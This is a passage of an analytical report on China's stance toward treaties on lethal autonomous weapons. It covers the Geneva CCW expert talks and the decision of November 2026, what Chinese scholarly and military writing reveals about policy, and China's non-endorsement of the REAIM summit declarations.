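Xiao does see a role for the United Nations. She praises the General Assembly resolutions on AI that China and the United States each sponsored in 2024, which were separate from those on autonomous weapons, and calls for an authoritative international mechanism to regulate AI-related behaviour. She does not appear to object to the Assembly working on AI. China's government objects to the Assembly only as a forum for autonomous weapons, so the two positions are compatible, but she does not defend Geneva as the alternative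 in her essay.

One essay in English is weak evidence of what Chinese scholars thought about the forum. Chinese international relations journals from 2024 and 2025 may well contain articles that argue directly for the CCW. Xiao does not mention the resolutions, but that does not show that her colleagues ignored them.

Tsinghua continued similar work in 2026. In February Xiao spoke about confidence-building measures at a summit on responsible military AI in Spain, according to CISS's *Xiao Qian Invited to Attend the Third REAIM Summit* (2026). In June, at a United Nations conference in Geneva, she presented the centre's unofficial dialogue with American experts, and the CISS delegation met China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian. On 1 July the centre hosted a seminar on the governance of military AI, with participants from the Academy of Military Sciences and several universities. Its themes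 included international legal norms and governance frameworks (CISS, 2026). At about the same time Robin Geiss, director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, told an audience at Tsinghua that a major global convention was unlikely in the short term, as Yang reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

### The Geneva talks in 2025 and 2026

The GGE had three years, from 2024 to 2026, to work out the elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". SIPRI explains that this phrase left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The experts met for ten days in 2025 and worked through a draft that the chair kept revising.

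By the end of the September 2025 session, many states thought the draft was ready. Brazil led a joint statement, backed by 39 parties to the CCW and three observer states, in favour of formal negotiations based on that text. China did not sign. Article 36's list of signatories suggests that the camps in the Tsinghua study had changed. Nine of the thirteen developing states signed, and none of the six countries in the American-led group did. But more than a dozen NATO members also signed, including France and Germany, which have large arms industries. Neither a gap in weapons research nor a shortage of diplomats can explain why those NATO members signed.

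A month later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs welcomed the group's progress and was a little more specific about its conditions. Before negotiations, it wanted consensus on how to characterise the weapons and what the rules should cover. China's position can therefore be checked against what the experts later produced.

The talks finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Their final report describes lethal autonomous weapons systems as weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention and can cause death. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, this description excludes cases where those planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing. Every participating state had to accept the wording, or at least not object to it. It includes lethality, as China had insisted, so China's first condition looks largely satisfied.

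The second condition has not been met. The ICRC complained that the experts had restated general principles of humanitarian law without agreeing on what to prohibit or restrict. The experts' report does ask armies to keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, duration and area of operation, and be able to deactivate them where feasible. But Human Rights Watch found that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the report. The final text does not mention predictability, reliability or explainability, which the thirteen states had wanted the law to guarantee. Zhu and his co-authors predicted that strict requirements would not survive, and so far they have been right.

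Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding instrument, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. That majority would have been enough to open negotiations if the CCW took votes, but it decides by consensus.

### The decision of November 2026

The CCW's parties met for their review conference from 16 November. Russia held up the first day with a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported, and the conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. The parties had several proposals for what the experts should do next, which 日本時事新聞 compared with the result:

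| Proposal | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Draft in a conference document | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal status remains open | 2028 | 10 days a year |

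The United States argued that governments could put a non-binding text into practice without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changed. The seven states replied that the remaining disagreements belonged in negotiations and that more discussion would only repeat the arguments.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report published by The News International. Supporters of a treaty gave way over a single night, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). They first accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements, and by 2 a.m. were proposing only to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to that wording too. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had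 replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The parties moved forward by changing the experts' task from listing elements of an instrument to writing the instrument itself. The experts must also advise in 2028 on whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. But they must agree on that advice by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block it again.

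China's role is hard to establish. The News International names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules, and Løvold blames Russia and the United States. Neither mentions China. The final document does not identify the states that objected, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. China did not block the decision, though any party could have. Three weeks earlier, it had abstained in the First Committee on a draft urging the CCW's parties to move to negotiations, which passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to 日本時事新聞. It is therefore unlikely that China pushed hard for negotiations in Geneva.

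The result still suits China's stated position fairly well. The experts will consider how existing law applies and whether states need to develop it before they recommend a legal form, which is the order China has long asked for. China did not need to obstruct anyone to get it, because Russia was willing to do so in public. In March 2026, Mako suggested in a piece for the Lieber Institute that the Geneva talks might show China's growing power to shape arms control. According to the available accounts, however, Russia and the United States did the most to shape the talks, which weakens that suggestion.

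What happened at the conference supports both sides of the argument over where to negotiate. Holding the talks in Geneva kept Russia and the United States in the process, as supporters of that forum had predicted, but also let them control the result, as critics had warned. The vote in New York showed what the majority wanted but did not change the outcome.

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to pursue rules elsewhere. 日本時事新聞 takes the opposite view for Japan, arguing that if China, Russia, North Korea and the United States stay outside a treaty, Japan would accept limits that didn't apply to its neighbours' weapons. A treaty without the major producers could still stigmatise the weapons and shrink the market for them, but this would do little to reassure a country that expects to face them.

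The experts meet again on 1 March 2027. They have already agreed on a description of the weapons, so China will find it harder to justify waiting by citing the lack of a definition, and the argument should move to what a treaty would prohibit. China says it supports a treaty but opposes negotiating one outside the CCW. If the treaty's supporters leave the CCW before the March meeting, China will have to decide whether to join their negotiations.

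## How far the scholarship reflects or explains Chinese policy

Outsiders can use Chinese scholars' writing to help predict whether China would join such negotiations only if that writing reveals something about the government's thinking. It reveals a fair amount about what worries Chinese specialists and what the authorities let them publish, but much less about how the government makes decisions. Researchers who survey this literature are wary of claiming that its authors have any influence.

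### Who writes, and what they can know

For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and closely studied 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using it. Members of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, or of its universities and academies wrote 20 of the 59. Engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 had no listed affiliation. Because Bresnick was looking for technical obstacles, his sample probably contains more engineers and fewer lawyers than the debate about treaties does.

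Bresnick points out that even military authors may not know about the latest developments, or may lack permission to discuss them. Criticising the army openly can also harm a career, so Bresnick treated an author's recommendation to improve something as a sign that the author thought it was deficient. This inference is reasonable, but some authors may recommend better sensors simply because every army wants them.

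*The PRC considers military AI ethics* (Metcalf, 2022) describes another way of writing cautiously. Because recommending policy is the Communist Party's prerogative, a military researcher who worries about accountability for autonomous weapons will summarise Western scholars who share that worry. For example, in PLA-funded work on the ethics of LAWS, scientists at the army's National University of Defense Technology cited only foreign publications and concluded that the best weapon at present combines people and machines. It is hard to tell whether they were advising the army or reporting a foreign debate.

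Chinese foreign-policy institutes are often close to the government. The China Institute of International Studies, for instance, is the foreign ministry's think tank. Its researchers may hear more of the diplomats' reasoning than university lawyers do, but this alone does not show that they are less willing to disagree. Wang Zhitao works at the Party's school, yet he favors binding China more tightly than its diplomats have offered to.

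Researchers abroad can disagree with China's government more openly. Guangyu Qiao-Franco, who co-wrote the Tsinghua study of the Geneva talks, teaches in the Netherlands, according to Radboud University's *When AI Pulls the Trigger*. In *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023), a paper with European Research Council funding, she and four co-authors argued that states could usefully agree on rules outside the CCW even without China, Russia and the United States. China's government opposes moving the talks out of the CCW. The five researchers drew their evidence on China from published sources and what they observed at the Geneva talks, so their independence did not give them access to the army's plans.

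### Human control and the Party

Official and military writers agree most clearly that people should keep control. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles that *PLA Daily* published between 2018 and mid-2026. The newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces. The number of articles that explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Most of that increase reflects heavier coverage, since articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period. Lim treats the repetition as evidence of what the army has publicly committed to, which may differ from what its officers believe.

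Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, mapped the Chinese debate more broadly, using official, military and academic sources. They identified three principles:

- **Sovereignty**: ethical standards for military AI should rest on national sovereignty instead of being universal.
- **Party-led human control**: people should control military AI under the Party's leadership.
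- **Strategic ambiguity**: China keeps its position vague to balance international cooperation against national security.

China's own documents offer some support for the first principle. In a 2021 position paper that Metcalf quotes, China asked countries to uphold humanity's common values but also to observe "national or regional ethical norms" when they develop and use weapons. Its 2022 proposal likewise let countries choose their own measures for weapons outside the ban.

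Party-led human control differs from meaningful human control. Scholars who defend meaningful human control want a person to exercise judgement over an attack, while the Party wants the army to obey the Party. A loitering munition that chooses its own target could meet the Party's requirement if an obedient commander launched it on the Party's authority, but still fail to meet the scholars' requirement. In a report on a Chinese AI research project, the South China Morning Post described a similar division of authority, with drones and robotic dogs at the front gaining more freedom to move and fire while people at headquarters keep command.

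The Party's insistence on control could also slow the adoption of autonomous weapons. Metcalf wrote in 2022 that army doctrine did not let an operator hand control of a weapon to software. But he expected the army to field such weapons once it was satisfied that it had solved the problem.

Researchers disagree about how prominent the Party is in this writing. Metcalf found that none of his sources on military AI ethics discussed the Party, and Lim found that operational arguments for human command outnumbered arguments about Party control by well over 20 to one. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, who also used official documents, made Party leadership one of their three principles. The difference may come from the choice of documents, or military authors may not mention the Party's authority because they take it for granted, and word counts cannot show which explanation is right.

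### Where scholars depart from the official line

The scholarship disagrees most clearly with Chinese military theory on escalation. According to that theory, China can control a crisis and even benefit from it. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed more than 50 Chinese articles on AI and future warfare and found that most of their authors feared that faster operations, unpredictable software and the delegation of decisions to machines would make conflicts harder to control. Some thought a conventional war could become nuclear. Most of these authors worked for the army or the defence industry. Some experts linked to the army wrote specifically that delegating decisions to lethal autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict.

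These authors contradict the army's theory of crises but support what Chinese diplomats say about the dangers of autonomous weapons. The army developed most of its theory before AI became important, so the authors may see themselves as updating it. Bresnick found no indication that Beijing would soon change its official guidance.

*PLA Daily* has also printed opposing views. In a 2021 column that Metcalf translated, a writer named Liang predicted that unmanned systems would eventually conduct nearly all combat, with very few human casualties. His opponent, Hong, replied that people must keep the "right to fire". Metcalf took the exchange as a sign that the army was undecided. The two writers disagreed less than the column's format suggests, because Hong accepted that machines might do the fighting as long as people commanded them.

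A Chinese contributor to a publication by the Stanley Center (2020), an American policy organisation, went further than Liang. The contributor wrote that people had no choice but to rely on autonomous systems in cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum, and predicted, without recommending it, that autonomous fighting "might be the only way out" once hypersonic weapons and swarms arrived. If this is correct, China's requirement that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time will be hard to meet, because nobody could react quickly enough.

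More recent military writing appears less worried. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 journal articles and news items from January 2024 to July 2025. RAND, the American research organisation that published their study, paid for it from its own income and philanthropic gifts. They found that the authors concentrated on "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and wrote little about escalation or about AI systems acting outside human control. They suggested three possible reasons:

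- Military researchers may not be interested in these risks or may not appreciate them.
- They may discuss them only in classified or internal journals.
- The army may leave them to civilian researchers.

The choice of journals is a simpler explanation. The RAND team drew on 16 titles, including *Control Theory and Applications* and *Tactical Missile Technology*, which are unlikely places to submit an essay on crisis stability. Bresnick searched a national database by keyword for his study of obstacles, a method that covers a wider range of publications. The RAND team also relied on abstracts or summaries where the full text was not online. Their findings are therefore weak evidence that Chinese specialists stopped worrying about escalation after 2022.

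### Is China's ambiguity deliberate?

China says it wants to ban some autonomous weapons while it develops weapons with more autonomy. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) recorded that on 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation in Geneva said it wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Chinese air force released details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements did not strictly contradict each other, because the delegation stressed that the ban would cover only use.

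One explanation is that China is vague on purpose. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson call its ambiguity strategic, and Ellis calls it an "intentional hedging strategy". Ellis's line-by-line coding is well suited to showing that Chinese documents for foreign and domestic audiences differ, but less suited to showing that somebody planned the difference. Judging by the bibliography of Ellis's thesis, many of the international documents were statements and position papers by diplomats, while the domestic ones came largely from military and state media. Because the two groups of documents had different writers as well as different audiences, the contrast could mean that diplomats and officers think differently.

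Qiao-Franco and Bode explain China's position as the result of competing practices in the economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy. Each area produces its own idea of how much control people should keep. An engineer may try to make a drone work without a radio link, an officer may want faster strikes, and a diplomat may want China to look responsible. Even if all three do their jobs well, the country can end up with an inconsistent position that nobody designed.

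Bode and colleagues found evidence for both explanations. They thought technological momentum and investment might make autonomous weapons impossible to stop, even if China intended to ban them, and that Beijing was still working out how to shape the technology. They also named three Chinese loitering munitions, the CM-501, CH-901 and WS-43, that can reportedly fly autonomously and identify and locate targets. But they thought China had a strategic motive for supporting a ban, because it wanted to restrain the United States. In Geneva they saw no clear urgency from the Chinese delegation, which fits either explanation.

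The conference paper *Unpacking China's roles in the governance of artificial intelligence* (2024) adds that domestic institutions do not form their views in isolation. It uses elite interviews and documents to examine how Chinese actors' contacts with foreign counterparts contributed to China's reluctance to propose rules.

The explanations can also be combined, since leaders may find an accidental muddle useful and leave it alone. Some evidence would still help to tell them apart:

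| Evidence | If the ambiguity is deliberate | If institutions want different things |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts of China's position papers | Officials chose vague wording to keep options open | Ministries and the army bargained over the wording |
| Announcements of new weapons | Diplomats knew in advance and prepared for them | The announcements surprised the diplomats |
| One institution's texts for home and abroad | The message changes with the audience | The message stays much the same |
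| A shift of influence between institutions | The position stays the same unless leaders' aims change | The position moves towards the stronger institution |

Outsiders are unlikely to see the drafts, but they could compare what the foreign ministry or the army publishes for Chinese readers with what the same institution publishes for foreign readers. That would be a better test than comparing diplomats' statements with newspaper articles.

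China's position has been stable so far, which is slight evidence of a deliberate strategy. Its 2022 working paper left a gap between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" weapons, and by early 2026 Mako had seen no new Chinese paper in the Geneva talks that might close it. But ministries that had struggled to agree on a text might also be reluctant to reopen it.

### The military AI summits

Chinese scholars also meet foreign experts at the summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), which a group of governments runs outside the CCW. CISS organised a group of Chinese experts to attend the Seoul summit in September 2024, at the invitation of South Korea's foreign ministry (CISS, 2024). Xiao Qian told one session that unofficial dialogues, such as her centre's with the Brookings Institution, could build trust between China and the United States. CISS also held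 a session on risks and trust-building, with participants from two other Chinese universities, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research and the AI company Anthropic.

China's government was less forthcoming. It did not endorse the summit's "blueprint" for military AI, though about sixty countries did, according to a Reuters report that Ellis cites. There is no sign that the scholars were defying their government. Unofficial talks let a government hear foreign proposals without committing itself to any.

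China also declined to sign a declaration on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed, and the United States was not among them, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, said that weapons must always remain under human control, that the United Nations should play its part in governing them, and that China would continue to bring AI into its armed forces. The foreign ministry's account of his remarks, as Geopolitechs relays it, gives no reason for China's decision not to sign.

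Jin Liang, a reporter for the *Beijing Daily*, did offer reasons. He wrote that China doubted vague phrases such as "responsible use", thought the framework could entrench Western dominance, and was catching up quickly and needed to preserve room to develop and deploy military AI. He wrote that the United States also wanted freedom of action, but described this as an attempt to keep its lead. Jin's article is commentary, not government policy, but if officials reasoned as he did, that would support the view that China deliberately keeps its options open.

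Xiao spoke at both summits and recommended confidence-building, but China endorsed neither text. Her presence was not a sign that it would in either case.
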